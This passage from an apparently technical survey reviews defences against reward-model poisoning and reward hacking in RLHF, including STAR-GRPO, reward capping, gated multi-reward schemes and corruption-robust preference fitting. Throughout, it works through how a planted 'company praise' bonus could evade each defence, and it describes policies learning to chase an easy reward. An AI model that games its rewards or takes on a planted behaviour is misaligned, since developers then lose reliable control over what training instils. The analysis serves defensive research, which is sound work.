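Tian and colleagues tested STAR-GRPO on medical questions with Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward by grading answers against a list of criteria, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite supplied the second score without that list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results, giving an average score of 0.317 with STAR-GRPO and 0.271 with ordinary GRPO. The share of criteria credited by the training judge but not by Claude fell from 24.6% to 22.0%, so most of the excessive credit remained.

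The settings in that experiment would not reduce the weight of a response with a moderate planted bonus. STAR-GRPO reduced a response's weight only when the training score exceeded the second score by more than about 0.16. A gap of 0.3 would reduce the weight to about 0.07, but a gap of 0.1 would have no effect. Ordinary differences between the judges can also hide a bonus. At times the training score averaged about 0.25 below the second score, so a response with that gap could receive a bonus of 0.3 and keep its full weight.

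No choice of settings helps if both scores contain the same poison. Tian and colleagues prove that if an attack adds the same amount to every score, a test based on the differences between the scores cannot do better than guessing. In another experiment, they used one reward model to score two versions of the same response, each split into tokens differently. STAR-GRPO prevented the policy from exploiting the mismatch between the versions. But a reward model poisoned to favour company praise would probably reward the praise in both.

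### Combining rewards for different qualities

Many developers now add up scores for correctness, style, length and other qualities. If an attacker can corrupt only some of these scores, the rest might outweigh the corruption. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests this for a judge that marks answers on a list of criteria. The paper weights the criteria using a statistical model from educational testing and compares the resulting advantages with those from clean marks.

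At 20% corruption, this method beat the baseline in all 19 test cases when the errors fell on 30% of the criteria. When they fell on every criterion, it did worse in 17 cases and better in none. It also did worse in all 19 cases when the judge was too lenient by an amount that varied with answer length. These results are consistent with the difference between one poisoned reward model and five, but the experiment measured advantages, not the behaviour of a trained policy.

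Automatic weighting can make poisoning worse. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) studies rules that give more weight to rewards with more room for improvement or more variation. When the experimenters replaced some length rewards with zero, the length reward appeared to have more room for improvement and its variance could rise, even though the answers had not changed. A planted bonus also adds variation, so some of these rules might give the poisoned reward more weight.

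*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can learn to pursue an easy reward instead of a harder one, even when both are accurate. Suppose a policy can always earn a point for a short answer, or try to solve the problem and earn a point 60% of the time, but can never earn both. If the rewards are added together, the short answer is the better choice because its average total is higher. The paper proves that GRPO moves towards the short answer from any starting point in a simplified model of this kind.

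Their solution is to choose one trusted reward, such as correctness, and count the other only when a response satisfies it. With brevity as the other reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were added. Such a gate would stop a poisoned style reward from promoting wrong answers, but it would not stop the policy from adding company praise to correct ones.

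Their automatic method for choosing the trusted reward could also select a poisoned one. It trains the policy briefly on each reward alone and picks the reward that changes the policy least, on the assumption that exploitable rewards cause large changes. In all their experiments, it picked the correctness reward, as intended. But a poisoned reward that favours a very rare behaviour might hardly change the policy in a short trial.

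### Capping the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score with

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability, according to the reward model, that the new response is better. They can also average it over several reference responses, but one was enough in their experiments.

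Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on a public preference dataset and compared the trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with the sigmoid reward and 0.1% with the raw reward. Rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, and WARM gave 60.7%. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0.0%, perhaps because the limits rose with the policy's scores. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which fits their view that much of the benefit comes from making PPO's critic more stable.

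A cap helps most against the very large bonuses that trigger attacks can produce. For a response that would otherwise match the reference, the sigmoid reduces a bonus of 2 to 0.38 and a bonus of 10 to 0.50. It also reduces a real 1-point improvement to 0.23. If the developer lowers β to restore the influence of that improvement, the planted bonuses have the same influence as about 1.6 and 2.2 points had before the cap, so the cap has removed most of the larger bonus but only about a fifth of the smaller one.

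The cap limits the bonus for each response but not how many responses can receive it. With β = 0.05 and a base rate of one in a thousand, a capped bonus of 0.5 is enough to make the KL-optimal policy produce the behaviour in 96% of outputs.

The sigmoid flattens as responses improve. If a response already scores 3 points above the reference, a planted bonus of 2 points adds only 0.04 to the bounded reward. This could slow a takeover by the planted bonus late in PPO training, but it also weakens the clean signal, because a further real improvement of 1 point adds only 0.03. Under GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation could undo the reduction when the clean scores are equal.

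Fu, Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping optimization when the training reward levels off, because the policy still had a high win rate at that point. For a rare planted behaviour, stopping early may protect the developer more than capping the reward does.

### The cost to good answers

A combination rule treats a lone dissenting model the same way whether that model is poisoned or right. If only one of five models correctly scores an unusually good answer 2 points above the other four, the minimum discards the extra 2 points, and the variance rule with λ = 1 puts the combined score 0.24 below the score the other four give. Coste and colleagues note that the minimum can lower performance because it is so conservative.

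STAR-GRPO can also discard useful training signal when the two judges legitimately disagree. In the medical experiment, the typical reliability weight ended near 0.78, and at times the method skipped about 11% of groups because they had too few scores it rated as reliable.

Selective penalties can reduce this drawback. He, Ye and colleagues trained an image generator to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.04 on every sample reached 9%, and GRPO without a penalty reached 28%. GARDO, which applies the penalty selectively, reached 38%, partly because it let most samples move away from the original model. That freedom would also make it easier for the model to learn a planted behaviour that the other reward models failed to flag.

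### Treating the labels as suspect

Other methods assume from the start that someone may have altered the preference data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward while discarding the share ε of comparisons that fit worst:

$$\max_\theta\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{n\in S}\log P_\theta(o_n\mid x_n).$$

Here S is the set of comparisons that the method keeps, N is the total number, and o_n is the label on comparison x_n.

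In the company-praise example, this could discard the wrong pairs. Suppose the method may drop 1,000 comparisons, the same number the attacker added. Dropping the poisoned pairs would leave 50 wins and 50 losses for praise, which no single preference explains well. Dropping the 50 losses instead would make all the remaining praise pairs consistent and leave 950 removals for other comparisons that fit poorly. The second choice gives a higher likelihood, so the method would keep the poisoned pairs and drop the evidence against them. The paper presents the method for data that cover all the relevant features well. The example doesn't meet that condition, because so few clean pairs compare answers with and without praise.

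*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) instead gives less weight to comparisons that the existing data reveal little about. A comparison with uncertainty u has weight min(1, χ/u), where χ is a chosen limit. This limits the influence of the first few poisoned comparisons, but each one also reduces the uncertainty about the feature that the attacker is promoting. In a simple case with one feature, an initial uncertainty of 1 and χ = 0.1, the first poisoned comparison has a tenth of its normal weight. After about 180 such comparisons, each new one has full weight.

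A developer could also look for the planted preference inside the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It uses these features to find preference pairs that strongly affect the reward model's safety judgements. This approach does not need two models to disagree, so it might work even if every available reward model learned from the same poisoned data. But someone would still have to recognize that a feature, such as praise for a particular company, is suspicious.
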